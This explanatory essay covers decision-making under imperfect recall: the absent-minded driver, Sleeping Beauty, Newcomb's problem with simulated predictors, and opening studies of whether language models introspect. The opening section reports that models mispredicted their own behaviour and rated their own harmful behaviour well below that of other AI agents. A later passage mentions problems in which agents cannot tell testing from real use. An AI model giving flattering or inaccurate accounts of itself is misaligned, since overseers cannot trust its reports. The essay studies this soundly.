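Later work has disputed whether the advantage comes from self-knowledge. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) argues that it could reflect other differences between the two models, such as their training data. Its tests compared models' judgements about sentences with the probabilities they assign to those sentences. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of very similar models. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that a model may predict itself by simulating its own processing, but deny that this shows it monitors its internal states. This distinction hardly matters for recovering a forgotten choice, because Mira does not need to observe her own mind at work if she can rerun Monday's reasoning accurately.

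*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports some evidence of self-knowledge: models' explanations of their own answers were more useful for predicting their behaviour than explanations from other models, even stronger ones. But Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, trained models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their answers and found no consistent advantage for a model predicting itself. They also gave GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro a simple maths problem with a short misleading statement added. Both models predicted that the statement would not change their answer, but it did in nine of ten trials for GPT-5.5 and all ten for Gemini.

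In the broadest test so far, *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) trained four newer models in the style of Binder and colleagues. All four became better at predicting their replies to single prompts. Llama 3.3's accuracy, for instance, rose from 45.8% to 73.6%. But the training did not make them noticeably better at describing their general tendencies, such as how often they give way when a user objects to a correct answer. The training also changed the models' behaviour, so some of what they had learnt about themselves was out of date.

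Blandfort and Pawar also compared models' descriptions of themselves with and without a record of their past behaviour. Across a range of behavioural tests, the unaided descriptions had almost no correlation with what the models did (0.04). The correlation rose to 0.19 when a model was given figures for its own past behaviour, and to 0.28 when a different model was given the same figures. The record helped, but having produced the behaviour gave the model no advantage in interpreting it. The models' descriptions were also biased in their own favour, as people's memories are. The models put their own rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points below the rates they gave for AI agents in general.

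*Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, describes the evidence for privileged access as mixed. Models can learn to predict some of their own short replies, but nobody has shown that they can reliably reconstruct their choices in general.

Reconstruction also requires an earlier choice, which a language model may never have made. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, told 17 models to think of a number from one to ten without revealing it, then asked in separate runs whether the number was one, whether it was two, and so on. If a model settles on a number before the question and answers honestly, its probabilities of saying yes to the ten questions should add up to one. For 11 of the models, all from April 2025 or earlier, the total was below 0.05, because they said no to almost everything. Even a total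 close to one could be a coincidence. One version of GPT-4o scored 1.085 with ten numbers, but 2.18 with three and 0.08 with twenty. Most of the models had apparently never picked a number, so even perfect self-knowledge could not have helped them recover it.

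## How should an agent choose when it cannot tell whether it has already chosen?

On Wednesday Mira knows that she has already made her forecast, even if she has forgotten what it was. An absent-minded agent, like Bob when he sees heads in matching pennies, doesn't know whether it has already chosen.

### The absent-minded driver

The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced the standard example in 1997. A motorway has two exits that look identical, and a driver who reaches one cannot remember whether he has already passed the other. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second 4, and driving past both 1.

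He would like to pass the first exit and take the second, but he can't follow that plan because he can't tell them apart. If he always exits he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. He can do better by leaving the choice to chance. Let p be the probability that he continues at any exit he comes to. Then:

- He leaves at the first exit with probability 1 − p, and gets 0.
- He leaves at the second with probability p(1 − p), and gets 4.
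- He passes both with probability p², and gets 1.

His average payoff is 4p(1 − p) + p², or 4p − 3p². This rises with p until its slope, 4 − 6p, reaches zero at p = 2/3, where the average payoff is 4/3. Continuing with probability 2/3 is therefore the *ex ante optimal policy*, which has the highest expected value as judged before the problem begins. He could carry it out by rolling a die at each exit and leaving on a one or a two.

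The die helps only because he forgets. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues note in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) that a lone agent with perfect recall can always do as well as possible without randomising.

The absent-minded driver's problem resembles Newcomb's, even though nobody predicts his choice, because what he does at one exit is evidence of what he does at the other. Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* points out that this correlation comes from his poor memory alone.

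### Does the plan survive on the road?

Piccione and Rubinstein argued that the driver may want to abandon the best plan once he is on the road. Economists already knew of people who abandon their plans because their preferences change, a problem Robert Strotz studied in the 1950s. But the driver's preferences stay the same, as Battigalli (1997) emphasises, and he learns nothing on the way that he did not expect to learn.

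The puzzle is easiest to see if the driver has no die. His best plan is then always to continue, which is worth 1. When he reaches an exit, he reasons that he is equally likely to be at either one, so leaving now would get him 0 or 4, an average of 2, and he wants to leave. But Piccione and Rubinstein, quoted in the notes *Paradox of the absentminded driver*, add that this reasoning can become circular. If he is the sort of driver who leaves, he would have left at the first exit, so this must be the first exit and he should continue.

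With a die, the argument for changing the plan runs as follows. Suppose the driver expects to continue with probability q. He always reaches the first exit and reaches the second with probability q, so the odds that he is at the first are 1 to q. He now considers continuing with some new probability p:

- At the first exit, the new policy is worth 4p − 3p², as it was before he set out.
- At the second exit, it is worth 4(1 − p) + p, or 4 − 3p.

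Weighting these by the odds gives

[(4p − 3p²) + q(4 − 3p)] / (1 + q)

which is highest when p = (4 − 3q)/6. If he planned to continue two times in three, then q is 2/3 and he now prefers p = 1/3, which would earn him an average of only 1. The calculation leaves his policy unchanged only when p and q are equal, which happens at 4/9. (The figure of 5/9 that sometimes appears is the probability of exiting.) A driver who continues four times in nine averages 32/27, about 1.19, compared with 4/3 for the original plan.

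### Choosing for one exit or for both?

Aumann, Hart and Perry called this analysis questionable in *The Absent-Minded Driver*. They agreed that the driver has different things to consider when he plans and when he acts, but denied any inconsistency.

The mistake is in the payoff at the first exit, 4p − 3p², which assumes that if the driver changes his probability now, he will also use the new one at the next exit. But he will have forgotten this decision by then, so it can't affect what he does there. If he is at the first exit, he controls only his choice there, and he should expect to use probability q at the next.

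At the first exit, continuing with probability p is then worth p × [4(1 − q) + q], or p(4 − 3q). At the second exit it is still worth 4 − 3p. The weighted average becomes

[p(4 − 3q) + q(4 − 3p)] / (1 + q)

and each increase in p changes it at the constant rate (4 − 6q)/(1 + q). If q is below 2/3, the driver should continue for certain, and if it is above 2/3, he should exit for certain. At exactly 2/3 the rate is zero and he has no reason to change anything:

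| What he does now | At the first exit (probability 3/5) | At the second exit (probability 2/5) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exits | 0 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Continues | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |

A policy is *stable* if an agent who expects to follow it has no reason, by its own decision theory, to abandon it. By this calculation, the optimal plan is stable. The rival answer isn't, because a driver who expects to continue four times in nine would gain about 0.92 by continuing now instead of exiting.

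The driver expects 1.6 at an exit, though his plan is worth only 1.33, because the higher figure is an average over the exits he reaches. That average counts each journey that reaches the second exit twice, and only those journeys yield more than zero.

The driver also knows his own policy perfectly but still can't tell which exit he is at. He can infer from it only that he has a 60% probability of being at the first. He could be certain from his policy only if he always exited, since he would then never reach the second.

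One weakness of the corrected answer is that it gives the driver no reason to continue two times in three. Exiting and continuing are equally good when q is 2/3, so any probability would do for this one choice. If he therefore always exited, he would get nothing.

The answer also depends on whether the driver has a die. Without one, no policy is stable under CDT. A driver who always continues would rather exit now, because that gives him an average of 2 instead of 1. A driver who always exits knows that he is at the first exit and would rather continue now, because he expects to leave at the next one and get 4. Under EDT, the driver takes his present choice as evidence that he makes the same choice at both exits. He therefore compares always continuing, worth 1, with always exiting, worth 0, so always continuing is stable.

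### Counting visits or counting journeys

The 60% figure came from counting visits to an exit, but the driver could have counted journeys instead. Philosophers debate the same choice of method in the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if tails, and after each waking they give her a drug that makes her forget it. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

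The case for 1/2 is that she started with that probability and has learnt nothing, since she knew all along that she would wake. The case for 1/3 is that if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, only about a third of the wakings would follow heads. The philosopher Adam Elga gave another argument for 1/3. Suppose she wakes on Monday and, after tails, on Tuesday as well. If she learnt it was Monday, she should think heads and tails equally likely. If she learnt the coin had landed tails, she should think Monday and Tuesday equally likely. The three possible wakings are therefore equally likely, and only one of them follows heads.

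Halpern (2018), in *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered*, finds this less compelling than it looks. If the coin lands heads 99% of the time but tails would bring 9,900 wakings, Beauty goes to sleep almost certain of heads and, on Elga's reasoning, wakes up 99% sure of tails. Halpern also objects that the probability of heads given that it is Monday may differ from the probability of heads given that she *learns* it is Monday, because learning it is a further event that a full description of the experiment would have to include.

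According to Halpern, the problem arises because Beauty doesn't know what time it is, and forgetting is only one way that can happen. Someone with a perfect memory who loses track of time can face the same problem if she knows that either one or two rounds have passed since the coin toss but not which.

Tewolde and colleagues state both rules for any decision problem with imperfect recall. *Generalised thirding* counts visits. The probability that the agent is at a particular decision point is the chance of reaching that point, divided by the expected number of times the agent will be in a situation that looks like this one:

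P(at this point) = P(reaching this point) / expected number of visits

*Generalised double halving* counts whole journeys, or courses of events. A journey that includes at least one such visit gets its original probability, divided by the chance that there is any visit at all:

P(on this journey) = P(this journey) / P(at least one visit)

The word "double" refers to Beauty giving heads a probability of 1/2 both when she wakes and if she then learns that it is Monday. Someone who started at 1/2, split the probability of tails equally between Monday and Tuesday, and updated in the ordinary way would move to 2/3 on learning that it is Monday.

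Neither rule can tell an agent what to do until it is combined with a view about what the present choice settles. Under CDT, the choice settles only what happens now. Under EDT, it is evidence of the same choice at every visit that looks the same. The driver's problem therefore has four possible combinations, and two of them give the wrong policy:

| Decision theory | What the driver counts | Probability of continuing | Average payoff per journey |
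|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Visits | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| EDT | Journeys | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| EDT | Visits | 0.53 | 1.28 |
| CDT | Journeys | 0.74 | 1.32 |

(For CDT with journeys, the driver needs a probability for each exit, so the calculation splits the probability of a longer journey equally between its two exits.)

Under CDT, the driver credits each choice only with its own effect, so a journey with two choices should count twice. Under EDT, he credits each choice with the effect of both, so counting the journey twice would count the same effects twice. An EDT driver who counts visits maximises his average payoff per visit, 2(4p − 3p²)/(1 + p), which he can raise by exiting sooner and making fewer visits. The rival answer of 4/9 mixes EDT and CDT, because the driver assumes that his choice settles what he does at the next exit but not what he did at the last one.

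A companion paper by Aumann, Hart and Perry, *The Forgetful Passenger*, has an example in which the wrong combinations lose money. A passenger's route forks at random. Half the time it ends at A after the first fork, and otherwise it goes on to a second fork and ends at B or C with equal probability. At each fork he may buy a $30 ticket that pays $100 if he ends up at C, and he can't tell the forks apart. Before he sets out, the chance of reaching C is one in four, so a single ticket would lose him $5 on average. But if he buys at every fork he gains:

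½ × (−$30) + ¼ × (−$60) + ¼ × ($200 − $60) = $5

Buying the tickets makes money on average because he can buy a second one only when his chance of reaching C has risen to a half. If he follows CDT and counts visits, he gives C a probability of 1/3, values the ticket at $33.33 and buys it. If he follows EDT and counts journeys, he keeps the probability at 1/4 but takes buying now as a sign that he buys at every fork, so he expects the same $5 gain. If he follows CDT and counts journeys, he values the ticket at $25 and turns it down. If he follows EDT and counts visits, he would pay up to $40, although always buying loses money on average at any price above $33.33.

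Aumann, Hart and Perry point out that the passenger's change of mind about the tickets is not a version of the driver's puzzle. The passenger makes two different decisions, turning down a ticket before the journey and buying one during it. The driver's puzzle compares what the driver plans to do at the exits with what he does when he gets there.

### When the best policy is also stable

The agreement between the driver's plan and his later choices is no accident. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proved a general result, which Tewolde and colleagues restate for any one-person decision problem that has a finite number of steps and lets the agent randomise separately at each decision:

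1. Every ex ante optimal policy is stable under EDT with journey counting.
2. Every policy that is stable under EDT with journey counting is also stable under CDT with visit counting.

An optimal policy is therefore stable under both combinations. The first part holds because, under EDT, the agent considers changing what it does at every visit that looks like the present one. What it does in that situation cannot affect whether it ever gets there, so the chance of at least one visit is the same under every alternative. Journeys that never pass through the situation are also unaffected. The alternative that looks best now is thus the one that would have looked best before the start, with the rest of the policy held fixed. If the whole policy was already optimal, changing one part of it can't improve it.

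The argument for CDT uses small changes. Suppose the agent becomes slightly more likely to choose some act, by an amount ε, each time it is in a given situation. Nearly all the effect on the value of the policy comes from occasions on which it departs from its old behaviour once. Departures on two visits in the same journey have a probability of around ε², which is negligible when ε is small. In the driver's case, raising p to p + ε changes his average payoff by

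(4 − 6p)ε − 3ε²

and 4 − 6p is exactly the expected number of visits, 1 + p, multiplied by the advantage of continuing just once under CDT. If departing once were an improvement, a small change in the policy would be an improvement too, and the policy could not have been optimal. The same reasoning connects EDT to CDT, because an EDT agent considers every change in how it acts in a situation, including the smallest.

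The result does not cover optimal policies that the agent cannot carry out, and it fails for CDT if the agent can't randomise, as the case of the driver without a die shows. It also relies on a narrow reading of EDT, in which a choice is evidence only about choices in situations that look exactly the same. If the agent also treats its choice as evidence about what it does in different but similar situations, it may have reason to abandon even an optimal policy.

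### A stable policy can be a bad one

A policy can be stable without being optimal, so the converse of the result is false. Suppose Mira has to choose A or B on each of two days, without knowing which day it is. She gets $10 if she chooses A both times, $5 if she chooses B both times, and nothing if her choices differ.

If her policy is always to choose B, CDT gives her no reason to change it. The other choice was or will be B, so choosing A today would leave her with nothing. Under EDT, choosing A today is evidence that she chooses A on the other day too, so she expects $10 from A and $5 from B, and she switches to A.

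| Mira's policy | Average payoff | Stable under CDT? | Stable under EDT? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | $10 | Yes | Yes |
| Always B | $5 | Yes | No |
| A one time in three | $3.33 | Yes | No |

The last policy in the table, choosing A one time in three, pays less than any other mixture. If she follows it, each option is worth $3.33 to her today under CDT, so she has no reason to prefer either. The policy is stable only because of this indifference.

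CDT's calculation is correct, because if Mira's other choice is B, she gets less by choosing A. But she would have to change both choices to do better, and under CDT she never regards herself as choosing more than one.

EDT helps her only if she takes today's choice as good evidence about the other day's. Tewolde and colleagues build this into their definition, but the earlier discussion of character suggests that she might not see her choice that way. Suppose Mira has chosen B for years and thinks that choosing A today would probably be a lapse. If she is certain that choosing B today means she chooses B on the other day too, EDT recommends A only if choosing A today makes it more than 50% likely that she also chooses A on the other day. Otherwise, she would stay at $5 because of what she knows about her own character.

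*Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a policy that earns nothing but is stable under CDT. An absent-minded driver passes three identical exits and gets 6 if he leaves at the third and nothing otherwise. If his policy is always to exit, he knows he is at the first exit, and continuing once would only make him leave at the second, which also pays nothing. He therefore has no reason to change, although he could average 0.89 by continuing with probability 2/3 at each exit. Always continuing would also earn nothing, so an EDT driver improves on always exiting only if he considers randomising.

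EDT has stable but bad policies too. In another of their examples, an agent goes left or right on two occasions. It can tell the occasions apart, but on the second it has forgotten what it did on the first. Going right twice is worth 2, going left twice is worth 1, and anything else is worth 0. Always going left is stable under CDT and under their version of EDT, because on each occasion the agent takes its behaviour on the other as given. The loss has no upper limit, because always going left remains stable however much going right twice is worth.

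Policy-based theories avoid these traps because the agent chooses a policy at the outset, such as "always choose A" or "always go right", and needs no belief about which occasion it is now facing. But it first has to find the best policy, which can be very difficult.

### How hard is it to find a good policy?

The driver's average payoff, 4p − 3p², is a polynomial in one variable. In general, the policy of an agent with imperfect recall has one variable for each option in each situation, and its value is a polynomial in all of them. Decision problems of this kind can also represent any polynomial. Finding the best policy therefore means finding the global maximum of a polynomial that may have many local maxima.

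If the agent remembers everything, a computer can find the best policy in time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem. With imperfect recall, even deciding whether some policy reaches a given value is *NP-hard*, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems with no known fast general method. Tewolde and colleagues showed in 2023 that this decision problem remains NP-hard even when the agent faces only one kind of situation and chooses at most three times.

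Stable policies are easier to find, because the agent need not compare distant peaks. A policy is stable under CDT exactly when no small change gives a first-order improvement, which mathematicians call a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker point. The results from 2023 and 2024 for a single agent are:

| What the agent wants | To very high precision | To moderate precision |
|---|---|---|
| To know whether a policy can reach a given value | NP-complete | NP-complete |
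| A policy stable under EDT | PLS-complete, with few options per decision | Fast, with few options per decision |
| A policy stable under CDT | CLS-complete | Fast |

A problem is "complete" for a class if it is among the hardest in that class. PLS and CLS are classes of problems that can be solved by making improvements until none are left, although this may take a very long time. Computer scientists believe CLS is the easier class. If the agent has many options at each decision, finding an EDT-stable policy is probably slow even at moderate precision.

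Checking whether a policy is stable is also easier under CDT, because the agent only has to ask whether any single act would do better now. Under EDT, it also has to consider every way of randomising, as the driver with three exits does. The two theories differ only for absent-minded agents. If the agent has forgotten things but always knows which decision it is facing, the two theories have the same stable policies, which are equally hard to find under either.

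The easier search is less useful if the agent cares how good its stable policy is. Under either theory, it is NP-hard to tell whether any stable policy reaches a given value. Tewolde and colleagues asked in 2024 whether CDT might suit agents with limited computing power, since its stable policies are consistently easier to find. Mira's example is a reason to doubt this, because an agent that looks only for stability may settle on always choosing B.

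They also found that these problems are no easier when they contain no chance events, because absent-mindedness can have the same effect as a coin flip. Suppose an agent goes left or right on two occasions that it can't tell apart. However strongly it favours one side, it is as likely to go left and then right as to go right and then left, so if only those two outcomes matter, they work like heads and tails.

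With several agents, there may be no stable arrangement, or equilibrium, as Bob's game of matching pennies showed. *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) proved that an equilibrium always exists if each agent considers changing only one choice at a time, as under CDT. Finding it is about as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an ordinary game. Under EDT, there may be no equilibrium if an agent is absent-minded, and even determining whether one exists appears to be harder than the NP-complete problems in the table.

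### Which methods work in practice?

*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight algorithms on 61 problems, some with millions of possible decision points. One group concerned AI agents that cannot tell whether they are being tested in simulation or used for real. Another resembled Battleship, except that the player forgets every shot that missed, much as a medical system might have to delete its data on unsuitable blood donors. The remaining problems were randomly generated.

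Gurobi, a commercial program that searches for the best policy and proves that it has found it, finished on only 28% of the problems and almost none of the larger ones. The other algorithms searched only for policies that are stable under CDT. Gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the policy a small step in the direction that improves it fastest, found such a policy on 72% of the problems, and a more elaborate version called AMSGrad did so on 98%.

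The most successful family of algorithms was *regret matching*, which researchers had used mainly to solve games such as poker. For each option in each situation, the algorithm keeps a running total of how much better that option would have done than the current policy. It then chooses among the options with positive totals, with probabilities proportional to those totals. The four versions of regret matching found the best value, or tied for it, on 70% to 74% of the problems, compared with 61% for AMSGrad and 44% for gradient descent. On one simulation problem with about four million decision points, a version of regret matching took 7 minutes and gradient descent took 45.

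Regret matching also needs no tuning, whereas the researchers tried 27 settings of AMSGrad on each problem and reported the best. But like the other fast methods, it can settle on a poor policy from some starting policies. In Mira's problem, starting with a policy of choosing A half the time leads at the next step to always choosing A, while starting with a policy of choosing A one time in five leads to always choosing B, and the policy stays there.

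Among the problems the paper reports in detail, the fast methods all found an optimal policy on every one that Gurobi finished. They did less well on some random problems. On one with about 35,000 decision points, they settled on policies worth between 0.92 and 0.95, while Gurobi found one worth 1.00 before it ran out of time. Tewolde and colleagues constructed a problem in which gradient descent and regret matching both stop at a stable policy that can be arbitrarily worse than the best one.

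## What if the prediction was an earlier run of the agent itself?

The absent-minded driver faces the same choice twice, but nobody predicts what he will do. In a Newcomb-type version, the agent's first choice would serve as the prediction of its second.

Suppose the assistant no longer asks Mira for a forecast. On Monday she sits in front of two dummy boxes and takes one or both. The assistant then gives her a drug that erases her memory of the session, and on Wednesday she faces two real boxes in the same room. The opaque one holds the million only if she took one box on Monday. She knows the procedure, but she doesn't know what day it is at either session.

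If it is Wednesday, taking both boxes gets her an extra $1,000. If it is Monday, taking one box will put $1,000,000 in Wednesday's opaque box. So Mira has a strong reason to take one box even under CDT, which until now has favored taking both.

A predictor with a powerful enough computer would not need the drug. It could simulate Mira's deliberation, see what the simulated Mira decides and fill the box to match. If the simulation is good enough, Mira can't tell whether she is the real Mira or the simulated one.

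### From a blog post to a calculation

The idea goes back at least to 2005, when it appeared in *Dude, it's like you read my mind* by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. He imagines someone standing in front of the boxes whose thoughts wander to a summer camp, a counsellor there and some hidden candy bars. This person counts the letters in "Camp Kirkville", "Andrew" and "candy bar", gets 27, and takes one box because 27 is odd. To foresee that choice, a predictor would have to foresee the memories that led to it, and if it could do that, it could foresee almost anything about him. Aaronson concludes that a reliable predictor must be running a copy of the person. The person could be that copy, so he should take one box. He can't find out whether he is the copy by pinching himself, because the copy would feel a pinch too.

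A reader objected that the predictor has to foresee only one decision, which might depend on a small part of the brain. Aaronson replied that he was defining a complete emulation of a person as anything that can predict the person's behaviour, and that people could base their choice on any memory they liked. But defining the predictor as an emulation doesn't show that it contains a second conscious person. Most people also don't base their choice on an arbitrary memory, and someone who would take both boxes in almost any mood is easy to predict without copying them.

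Neal made a similar argument in 2006, in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*. A mathematics student later arrived at it independently in the post *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*. Neal's August 2026 paper develops the argument in more detail and limits it to predictors that are almost never wrong. He finds it strange that earlier philosophers overlooked it. In 1979 David Lewis suggested predicting a person's choice by making a replica and watching what it did, but he didn't ask how the person would know they weren't the replica.

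### Why CDT recommends one box

In Neal's version, the predictor scans the participant's brain and body, simulates her deliberation faster than real time, and fills the boxes before the real participant starts to deliberate. He assumes that she thinks herself equally likely to be the real participant or the simulated one, and that either way she wants the real participant to get as much money as possible. The real participant's winnings are then:

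| | She is real; simulation took one | She is real; simulation took both | She is simulated; real one takes one | She is simulated; real one takes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Gain from taking one | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

Neither act dominates any more. But the gain in the bottom row depends only on which participant she is, whatever the other one does, so CDT needs no other probability:

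½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500

In the post, the student also assumes even odds on what the other participant does. Taking one box is then worth $750,250 and taking both is worth $250,750, so the difference is the same.

CDT would recommend one box even if she were fairly sure that she was real. If c is her credence that she is the simulation, the two acts are equally good when

c × $1,000,000 = (1 − c) × $1,000

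which gives c = 1,000 / 1,001,000, or 1/1001. Above that, she should take one box. Someone who is 99% sure that she is the real participant still gains $9,010 on average by doing so.

In the student's theory, causes always come before their effects, though some readers of the post complained that a theory in which a choice can affect an earlier prediction is no longer CDT. The simulated agent decides, the predictor acts on that decision, and the real agent decides afterwards. The agent just doesn't know whether she is the simulated agent or the real one. One commenter compares her to someone who knows she is descended from a famous person but not whether she is the grandchild or the great-grandchild.

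A better objection is that this is no longer Newcomb's problem, because the agent can't be sure that the predictor has already filled the boxes. Neal is willing to accept this, and says that a Newcomb problem with a nearly perfect predictor is then impossible. Either way, he thinks EDT loses some of its appeal. Many people feel that taking one box must be right when the predictor is almost never wrong, but if such a predictor has to simulate them, CDT also recommends taking one box.

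### Why EDT gives a larger figure

Neal calculates that under EDT, taking one box is worth $999,000 × R more than taking both, where R is the predictor's accuracy. When R is close to 1, this is nearly twice the CDT figure, because EDT also treats the agent's choice as evidence about the other participant's choice.

Her own choice of one box gains $499,500 on average, as before. It also raises the probability that the other participant takes one box from 1 − R to R, an increase of 2R − 1. The other participant's choice is worth as much on average as hers, since it gains a million if that participant is the simulation and loses $1,000 if not. The total is

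$499,500 + (2R − 1) × $499,500 = $999,000 × R

At R = 0.5 her choice is no evidence about the other participant's, and both theories give $499,500. In the ordinary problem, EDT recommends taking one box only when R is above 0.5005. Here it does so at any accuracy above zero, because if she is the simulation, her choice causes the box to be filled.

The same advice follows if Mira chooses a policy before the game begins. Suppose she settles on taking one box with probability p, and that the simulated and real Miras randomise independently. The opaque box is full with probability p, and the real Mira collects the extra $1,000 with probability 1 − p, so the policy is worth

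$1,000,000p + $1,000(1 − p)

Aaronson uses this formula to show that tossing a coin doesn't avoid the problem. The value rises by $9,990 with each percentage point added to p, so the best policy is always to take one box. That policy is also stable under CDT, while always taking both boxes is not, because taking one box gains $499,500 whatever the other run does. Mira therefore can't get stuck with a bad policy here, though she could when she had to choose A or B on two days.

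### How much depends on the assumptions?

In the version with the drug, the agent in both runs is the living Mira, so nobody doubts that she is conscious on Monday or that she cares what she will be paid on Wednesday. Both points are open to doubt when the earlier run takes place on a computer.

It is unclear whether the simulation is possible. Under classical physics, the predictor could measure a brain to any precision, but under quantum physics it could not copy an unknown state exactly. A rougher copy might be enough. Neal suspects that it could produce a conscious being much like the participant, but that some simulated people would often choose differently from the originals, because a stray memory or a broken pencil could change someone's decision. An artificial intelligence on an ordinary digital computer would be easy to copy perfectly, though Neal leaves open whether two identical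 runs of it would be two conscious beings or one.

If a simulation has no experiences, anyone who notices that she is having some can conclude that she is real. Neal thinks she should then take both boxes, but she would need to be very confident that simulations have no experiences. Suppose Mira thinks there is a probability s that the predictor ran a conscious simulation of her. There is one real run and possibly a simulated one, so if she counts runs as the driver counted visits, her credence that she is the simulation is s / (1 + s). This is more than 1/1001 if s is more than 1/1000. A sceptic who allows a 1% chance that simulated people are conscious should therefore still take one box under CDT, if she knows that the predictor uses simulation. The same calculation applies to someone who only suspects that the predictor uses simulation, a case that Neal sets aside.

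Policy-based theories recommend one box even if the simulation isn't conscious, because its output still determines whether the box is filled. Neal argues that functional decision theory is superfluous when the simulation is conscious, since CDT already recommends one box. He doesn't know whether an unconscious simulation could be too accurate to count as mere statistics. If it could, functional decision theory would recommend one box and CDT would recommend both.

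The simulated participant also has to care how much money the real one gets. If she doesn't, she should decide as though she were real, because nothing she does matters to her if she is simulated, and CDT again recommends taking both boxes. Neal thinks such indifference would be bizarre and perhaps incoherent. He argues that a person changes from minute to minute, so someone who cared only about "me", and not about people who closely resemble her, would have no reason to care about her own future.

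This argument is not conclusive. The simulation and the real participant both continue from the woman the predictor scanned, so the simulation is not an earlier stage of the real participant in the way that Monday's Mira is an earlier stage of Wednesday's. The simulated woman presumably ceases to exist soon after deciding, and she could care about her own future without caring about the real participant's. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* assumes that she does care about the real participant, but also acknowledges that she may not. She only needs to care a little, though. If she thinks she is equally likely to be real or simulated, taking one box is better as long as, when simulated, she values a dollar for the real participant more than a thousandth as much as she would if she were real. The simulation's end doesn't affect the comparison, because it comes whichever act she chooses.

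The argument also requires that neither participant can tell whether she is simulated or real. If the simulated room has a flaw that reveals it is simulated, then under CDT the simulated participant takes one box, and the real one takes both and leaves with $1,001,000. But the prediction is then wrong, and a predictor that often made this mistake would not be accurate. Similarly, if Mira had a calendar in the version with the drug, she would take one box on Monday and both on Wednesday. Not knowing the date costs her $1,000 under CDT, but it also makes Monday's choice a good prediction of Wednesday's.

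The assumption of equal credence matters least. Each play of the game includes exactly one simulated run and one real one, so Mira gets one half whether she counts runs or whole plays, provided she divides each play equally between its two runs. Even if she had reason to favour one answer, her credence could be far from one half without crossing the break-even point of 1/1001.

### When the predictor runs several simulations

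A predictor that can't simulate people perfectly might run several simulations and follow the majority. This makes sense only if the simulations can differ, so the predictor would add randomness to represent what it doesn't know about the participant's brain. Neal considers three simulations and a participant who may randomise, for example by rolling dice. He assumes that the real participant and the three simulated ones each take one box with the same probability p, and that their dice rolls are independent.

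At least two of the three simulations take one box with probability

q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

and the real participant wins $1,000,000q + $1,000(1 − p) on average. This is highest when p(1 − p) = 1/6000, which makes p about 0.99983. She should take both boxes about once in 6,000 times.

She gains because a single simulation that takes both boxes can't change the majority. If all the others are certain to take one box, taking both costs her nothing when she is a simulation and gains her $1,000 when she is real. But if she took both often, two simulations might do so at once and lose her the million. The best mix of the two choices is worth only eight cents more than always taking one box. If the small prize were $100,000, she should take both boxes about 1.7% of the time, which would gain her about $843 over always taking one.

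CDT leads to the same probability from the participant's point of view. She is now real with probability ¼ and simulated with probability ¾. If she is simulated, her choice matters only when the other two simulations disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). Her gain from taking one box is therefore

¾ × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000 − ¼ × $1,000

This is zero at p = 0.99983. If p were slightly higher she would prefer to take both boxes, and if it were slightly lower she would prefer to take one, so the policy is stable. Neal takes the result to refute the view that the real and simulated participants are one person who necessarily makes the same choice everywhere.

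But the formula also allows a much worse stable policy. Suppose Mira expects every run to take both boxes. If she is a simulation, taking one box won't produce a majority, and if she is real, it will lose her $1,000. CDT therefore recommends taking both, and the real Mira leaves with $1,000. This problem arises only if she expects the other runs to take one box less than about once in 6,000 times, and it didn't arise with one simulation. EDT would recommend taking one box if she took her choice of policy as evidence that all the runs follow the same policy.

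### When the prediction comes from a group

One reader pointed out that if Aaronson's argument became famous, the predictor could check whether a person knew and accepted it, and would no longer need to simulate anyone. The person would then have no simulated twin and could take both boxes.

Neal thinks most realistic predictors would work like this, by grouping people and using records of how each group's members have chosen. Suppose 80% of participants belong to a group in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a group in which 55% do. If the predictor expects one-boxing from everyone in the second group and a random 13.9% of the first, it correctly predicts the choices of 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers. That is easily accurate enough for EDT to recommend taking one box.

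Neal argues that a participant should take both boxes. The predictor has relied on other people's choices, so she can't now be in an earlier run of her own deliberation. He illustrates this with an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, in which the predictor treats a whole population alike. Suppose someone in Toronto knows that either 80% or 20% of the city's people would take one box, and considers both equally likely. The predictor knows which figure is correct, and fills everyone's opaque box if it is 80% and nobody's if it is 20%.

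If she thinks of herself as a typical Torontonian, then if she takes one box, it is 80% likely to be full, so EDT recommends taking one. But everyone in Toronto has the same thing in the opaque box, and those who take both boxes always leave with $1,000 more than those who take one. The usual claim that one-boxers end up rich is false there. Neal suspects that people still favour one box because they can't picture what links their choice to other people's, which might be genes, the climate or a book from a local shop. He thinks people should take both boxes whether or not they know the link, just as they should in the case of Pollock's gene.

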